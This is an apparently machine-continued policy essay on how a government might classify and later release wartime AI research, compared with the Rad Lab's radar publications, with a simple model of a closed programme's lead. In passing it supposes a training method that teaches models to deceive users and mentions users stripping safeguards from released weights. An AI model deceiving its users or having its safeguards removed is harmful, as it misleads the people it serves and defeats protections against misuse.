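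How much the rival already knew would depend on how long the research had been secret. In peacetime, an AI lead does not last long. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found that since January 2026 the best models with published weights had been an average of four months behind the best closed ones. *How far behind are open models?* reports a gap of four to six months on public tests and eight to ten months on private ones, whose questions developers cannot see in advance. So at the start of a war, each side would probably understand most of what the other was doing. After four years of secrecy, officials would be much less sure what the enemy knew, and cautious ones would assume that it still had something to learn.

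### Who would own the results

The Rad Lab had no products to sell, and the government had paid for its work and could choose how to publish it. Companies own most frontier AI, and the US government seems content with that. Robles (2026) reported in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that the vice president had praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them.

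Whether results from joint projects between government and companies would be released and used will depend on what officials and companies agree. The White House's *Executive Order 14363* (2025) launched the Genesis Mission, a federal programme to speed up science with AI, and compared its urgency to that of the Manhattan Project. It requires the Secretary of Energy to set policies on ownership, licensing, trade secrets and commercial use for whatever the programme produces, including discoveries from experiments that AI directs.

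After the Second World War, companies increasingly kept the rights to inventions they made with government money. In 1947 the Attorney General recommended that the government own or control all the technology it paid for. But the U.S. Senate's *Preliminary Report re Patent Practices of the Dept of Defense* (1961) describes how the Department of Defense, which was then paying for about half of all American research and development, took only a free licence to use its contractors' inventions for government purposes. The contractors kept the exclusive commercial rights.

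If AI companies did wartime research on such terms, the public might never see a training method even after the government declassified it, because the company could still keep it as a trade secret. The government could best prevent this during the war, when it would be paying for the work and supplying the chips and so would have more to offer the companies than it would later. It could write a duty to publish into the contracts and set aside money for the writing, as OSRD did for the Series.

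*Open global investment as a governance model for AGI* proposes sharing the gains from AGI by encouraging people around the world to buy stock in the companies that develop it. This could spread the profits widely, but it would not teach anyone else how the technology works.

Most of the Rad Lab's staff returned to universities, where teaching and publishing were part of the job, but most AI researchers would stay at their companies or move to competitors. Those who moved would still spread tacit knowledge, though mainly to companies that could afford to hire them. If AI had done much of the wartime research, fewer people would have learned anything to take with them.

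### Deadlines for declassification

Officials who classify AI research would at least have to set a date or event for its declassification. The 2009 executive order on classification, which the White House's *21st Century Government* gives in full, requires this. They could choose the end of the war, which would come close to the Stewart committee's rule. If they cannot settle on an earlier date, the research is normally declassified after ten years, though they can extend this to 25. The order also forbids officials to classify information to restrain competition or hide mistakes, or to classify basic scientific research that is not clearly related to national security.

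These deadlines do not cover the key design concepts of weapons of mass destruction, and officials might argue that some AI models belong in that category. Deadlines have also proved weak in practice. David's *Can We Finally See Those Records?* describes a 1995 order that was supposed to release huge numbers of government records, some from the Second World War. Later presidents postponed the deadlines and added exemptions, and relatively few high-level records came out.

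A new law could remove the deadlines. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) treats the Atomic Energy Act as a precedent for classifying sensitive AI research. An AI law modeled on that act might keep results secret simply because nobody had reviewed them.

### Methods, weights, data and safety findings

An AI programme produces several kinds of results, and a government could release some without the others.

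Training methods are the closest match to the contents of the Series. Someone who reads about a better method still needs chips, data and skilled staff to use it, just as a reader of *Microwave Magnetrons* still needed a workshop. The editors of the Series could separate general techniques from military equipment, but this is harder with AI because the same training method may improve both a model that helps doctors and one that attacks computer networks.

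Weights are ready to use as soon as they are released. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) accepts that publishing them has clear benefits, including for safety research, but warns that nobody can take them back, that users can remove the safeguards, and that later improvements can give a model abilities its developers did not find in testing. The paper's most serious example is a model with expert knowledge of viruses, which could help amateurs make biological weapons.

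A model is hard to recall once its weights have leaked. In March 2023 somebody leaked the weights of a language model that Meta had shared only with approved applicants. According to *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025), Meta first tried to get the copies taken down, then in July published the weights of the next version itself. OpenAI had been more cautious with GPT-2, an earlier model, releasing a small version first and the full one later. A government could release wartime models in stages too, starting with the weakest and stopping if people misused them.

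The government could also let people use a model over the internet while keeping the weights private. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) suggests that a single national project could allow many companies to adapt its models and compete to sell access. Most people would get most of the practical benefit this way, and faster than readers benefited from the Series, since using a model takes little training. But customers would not learn how to build a model. Forethought also points out that the project could easily reverse this policy. The government could not have taken back 150,000 radar books, and it is partly an advantage for the public that a release cannot be undone.

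Data would probably be the hardest to release in full. A wartime training set might mix private messages, copyrighted books and intelligence reports. Even a collection of harmless items could stay secret, because the 2009 order lets officials classify a compilation that reveals something its separate items do not. Scientific measurements should be easier to release. If a wartime laboratory tested thousands of new materials, publishing the results would save others from repeating the experiments, and the results might stay useful longer than the AI models trained on them.

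The case for early release is strongest for safety findings. For example, a laboratory might discover that a common training method teaches models to deceive their users. Each side in a war would be safer if the other stopped using that method. OSRD's early release of medical results is a precedent. Some safety findings would have to wait, because readers could use a report on how to get around a model's safeguards to do it themselves. Developers would need time to fix such a weakness before anyone published it.

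### Arguments for and against release

AI Futures Project's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* makes a strong case for openness about advanced AI. Its author used to oppose openness because he feared it would lead to an intense race. He now thinks that rivals will race about as hard as they can anyway, and that the Chinese government will find out about a secret American project whether or not the American public does. He cites the Manhattan Project, which was kept secret from Congress but not from the Soviet Union.

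If he is right, secrecy would mostly keep information from a country's own citizens and scientists. He expects that only a few dozen people in a secret project would judge whether its AI was trustworthy. He wants companies to publish what their best models can do and why they consider them safe. He would also have them give at least 10,000 outside researchers monitored access to the models they use internally, while keeping the weights secret. A government at war probably wouldn't admit 10,000 outsiders, but it could clear a few hundred and publish the safety arguments when the war ended.

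There is also an economic argument for releasing a single project's methods, because doing so would let competitors return. Forethought expects such a project to give the public less access to advanced AI, since no competitors would push it to sell better products to more people for less money. The history of OSRD gives some support, because *Organizing Crisis Innovation* (Gross and Sampat, 2020) credits its research with transforming civilian life after helping to win the war.

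The strongest argument against release is that criminals or terrorists could use the results. Stewart's committee was thinking of rival governments and did not have to worry about such groups, who could do little harm with a book about radar. A small group might do great harm with a model that could design a virus. The committee's point that rivals would catch up does not answer this objection, because such a group could not have built the model itself.

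The argument about rival governments depends on where a country's lead comes from. Suppose country A has ten times as many chips as country B and discovers a training method that needs half as much computing. While the method is secret, A can do 20 times as much training as B. After A publishes it, A can still do ten times as much. A country with a large lead in chips therefore gives up only part of its advantage by publishing its methods, while a country whose lead comes entirely from better methods would give up all of it.

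These arguments support a partial release. The case is fairly strong for publishing safety findings and general methods, even while a rival remains, but much weaker for publishing the weights of the most capable models, at least until others have equally dangerous models.

### A simple model of the lead

How much a release would help outsiders depends on how far ahead the closed programme was. A simple model, in which most of the numbers are invented, illustrates this.

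Suppose the cost of getting a given result from AI falls by a constant factor every year. Let c be the natural logarithm of that factor inside the closed programme, and o the logarithm of the factor outside it. If the research stays closed for T years, the programme builds a lead of

T(c − o)

on the logarithmic scale. Outsiders improving at the rate o would need

T(c − o)/o

years to make up that lead by themselves. A full release on the last day of the closure would save them this much time.

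A published estimate can serve as c. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, tracked the cheapest way to reach a given score on five tests of mathematics, science and games of skill. They found that the cost had fallen 13-fold a year, which makes c about 2.565. Assume that outsiders manage only a 4-fold fall, so o is about 1.386, and that the closure lasts four years. The lead is then

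4 × (2.565 − 1.386) ≈ 4.72

which corresponds to a factor of about 112. The time saved is

4.72/1.386 ≈ 3.4 years

Other assumptions give very different results for the same four-year closure:

| Yearly fall in cost, inside | Yearly fall in cost, outside | Lead after four years | Time saved by full release |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13-fold | 4-fold | 112-fold | 3.4 years |
| 13-fold | 2-fold | 1,785-fold | 10.8 years |
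| 3-fold | 2-fold | 5-fold | 2.3 years |
| 3.6-fold (c halved) | 4-fold | None | None |

If a shortage of chips or staff halved c, outsiders would finish ahead of the programme by a factor of about 1.5, and they would have little to learn from it about making AI cheaper.

A large saving can be a bad sign. In the second row, release saves outsiders almost 11 years because the closure had slowed them so much. Outsiders could be slowed this much if the government took most of the chips. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* notes that the Defense Production Act might let a president take them, which would in effect ban frontier training outside the government's project, though experts disagree about whether this would work without Congress or the courts.

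### What the 13-fold figure measures

Part of the 13-fold fall comes from cheaper hardware, which a government cannot release by publishing reports. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) estimated that the price of achieving a given test score was falling 5- to 10-fold a year. To reduce the effect of changing profit margins, they then looked only at models with published weights, which many companies can offer. After also removing the fall in hardware prices, they estimated that better algorithms accounted for about a 3-fold fall a year. The third row of the table uses that figure, with an assumed 2-fold rate outside, and is a better guide to what published methods alone could provide.

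The rate also slows as an achievement ages. Roodman and Bye found that the cost of a new level of performance falls about 75-fold a year at first and 4.7-fold a year two years later. Outsiders who had lost contact with the newest research would mostly be making older kinds of AI cheaper, so the assumed 4-fold rate is reasonable, though nobody has measured progress under such conditions. Some tests do not show a steady trend. On a set of hard mathematics problems, costs changed little between 2025 and 2026 and then dropped sharply in the middle of 2026, according to TechSpot's *The cost of AI performance is falling so fast* (2026).

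*The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) uses a price index that adjusts for the quality of the models on sale, and finds a much smaller decline of 0.73 log points a year, or about 2-fold. The price of a completed task stopped falling because newer models produce much more text while working through a problem.

The size of the lead therefore depends heavily on the measure, but the time saved depends on it less. The time saved equals T(c/o − 1), so it depends only on the length of the closure and how many times faster the closed programme improves than outsiders do. If it improves twice as fast on the logarithmic scale, a four-year closure saves four years whether c is 0.73 or 2.565.

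A closed programme could also be ahead of outsiders without being ahead of where peacetime research would have been. Suppose AI would have improved 13-fold a year for everyone without a war. After four years, costs would have fallen about 29,000-fold. A closed programme that kept up the same rate would achieve the same reduction, while outsiders' costs would have fallen only 256-fold. A full release would then bring outsiders to where they would have been without the war, after four years of worse AI.

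The public would be better off only if the closed programme progressed faster than the peacetime rate. If it progressed 20-fold a year, it would finish 5.6-fold ahead of peacetime, or about eight months of normal progress. If the war halved c, it would finish two years behind.

### How quickly the results would lose value

The saving of 3.4 years assumes that the government releases everything at once and that outsiders can use it immediately. Neither happened with radar. Most of the Series came out more than two years after Japan surrendered, and Gross found no sudden catch-up by inventors outside OSRD's network once the secrecy orders ended.

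Delay would do more harm in AI. Outsiders would probably speed up after a war, as they got back their chips and staff. If they returned to gains of 13-fold a year, they would make up the 112-fold lead on their own in about 22 months. Books published on the Series' schedule would then describe methods that most readers had already matched. The normal ten-year classification period would be far too long even if outsiders stayed at their slower wartime rate.

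This creates a problem for officials who want to wait until release is safe, because the weights of a wartime model become safer to publish once outsiders have equally capable models, and by then few people need them. In October 2026 Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* estimated that the best published weights were six to seven months behind closed models in cyber capabilities, such as finding flaws in software. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) reported an estimate of four to seven months from a British government institute. The gap might widen in a war, when outsiders could no longer study the newest closed models or buy enough chips. But if it stayed under a year, a cautious government would release models mainly of historical interest.

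AI could also rediscover secret results, as other scientists did with the matched filter, and might do it much faster. A government that uses a new kind of AI in a war can't hide the AI's existence forever, and once people know that something is possible, they have a reason to keep looking for a way to do it.

Rediscovery would be harder where a result depends on expensive experiments. An AI system can work out a new algorithm from published ideas, but it cannot easily predict how a model behaved after months of training on hundreds of thousands of chips. Records of failed experiments might also keep their value, because they would save other laboratories from paying to repeat them. If officials had time to clear only part of the archive, they would do better to choose these records over a list of the programme's successes, which outsiders would be most likely to have repeated.

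A leak would help outsiders more than the programme's own researchers. Under the 2009 order, disclosing information without permission does not declassify it. The former staff who understood a method best might therefore be unable to discuss it, even when anyone could read about it online.

### First arrival and wide access

Releasing secret results after a war may have little effect on when the most important AI systems are first built. Suppose a transformative system, one that would change society as much as the Industrial Revolution did, requires a 1,000-fold improvement over AI at the start of the war. A closed programme that improved its AI 13-fold a year would build the system in 2.7 years, while outsiders improving theirs 4-fold a year would need five. If the war ended after four years and the government then released everything, outsiders would get the system one year sooner, but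 it would already have existed for more than a year.

When the system first arrived would depend on how the war changed the pace inside the programme. If the pace rose to 20-fold a year, the system would arrive after 2.3 years, about five months earlier than at the peacetime rate of 13-fold. If the war halved c, nobody would have the system when the war ended.

The timing of the closure makes it more likely that important AI results would first be found in secret. Situational Awareness says that most scientists at first dismissed the idea of an atomic bomb, and that the government acted after experiments had convinced them. It predicts that growing evidence will persuade scientists and then officials about AI in the same way. If so, a government would close AI research just when the most important results were near.

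Even without a war, the public may not hear about a new AI capability at first. AI Futures Project guesses that companies usually announce a new capability three to nine months after they first have it. It expects the company that builds AGI to stay silent for longer, and meanwhile to use the system to build stronger ones. A wartime programme would have even more reason to do both. By the end of the war, its best system might be far more capable than the first one that mattered, and the constant rates in the simple model would then no longer apply.

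The people inside the programme would also have made the main decisions about the system before its methods were released, such as which orders it should obey and how much to trust it. Publishing the methods later would let outsiders find mistakes, but perhaps too late to correct them. Radar did not raise this problem, because the Rad Lab's sets did not act on their own.

A government that had such a system might also see less reason to publish. Stewart's committee thought American scientists needed the wartime results, so it accepted that rivals would read them too. If AI inside the programme were doing most of the research, the government could keep making progress without sharing results with anyone outside. It might then release useful products, such as new medicines, but keep the system that designed them to itself.
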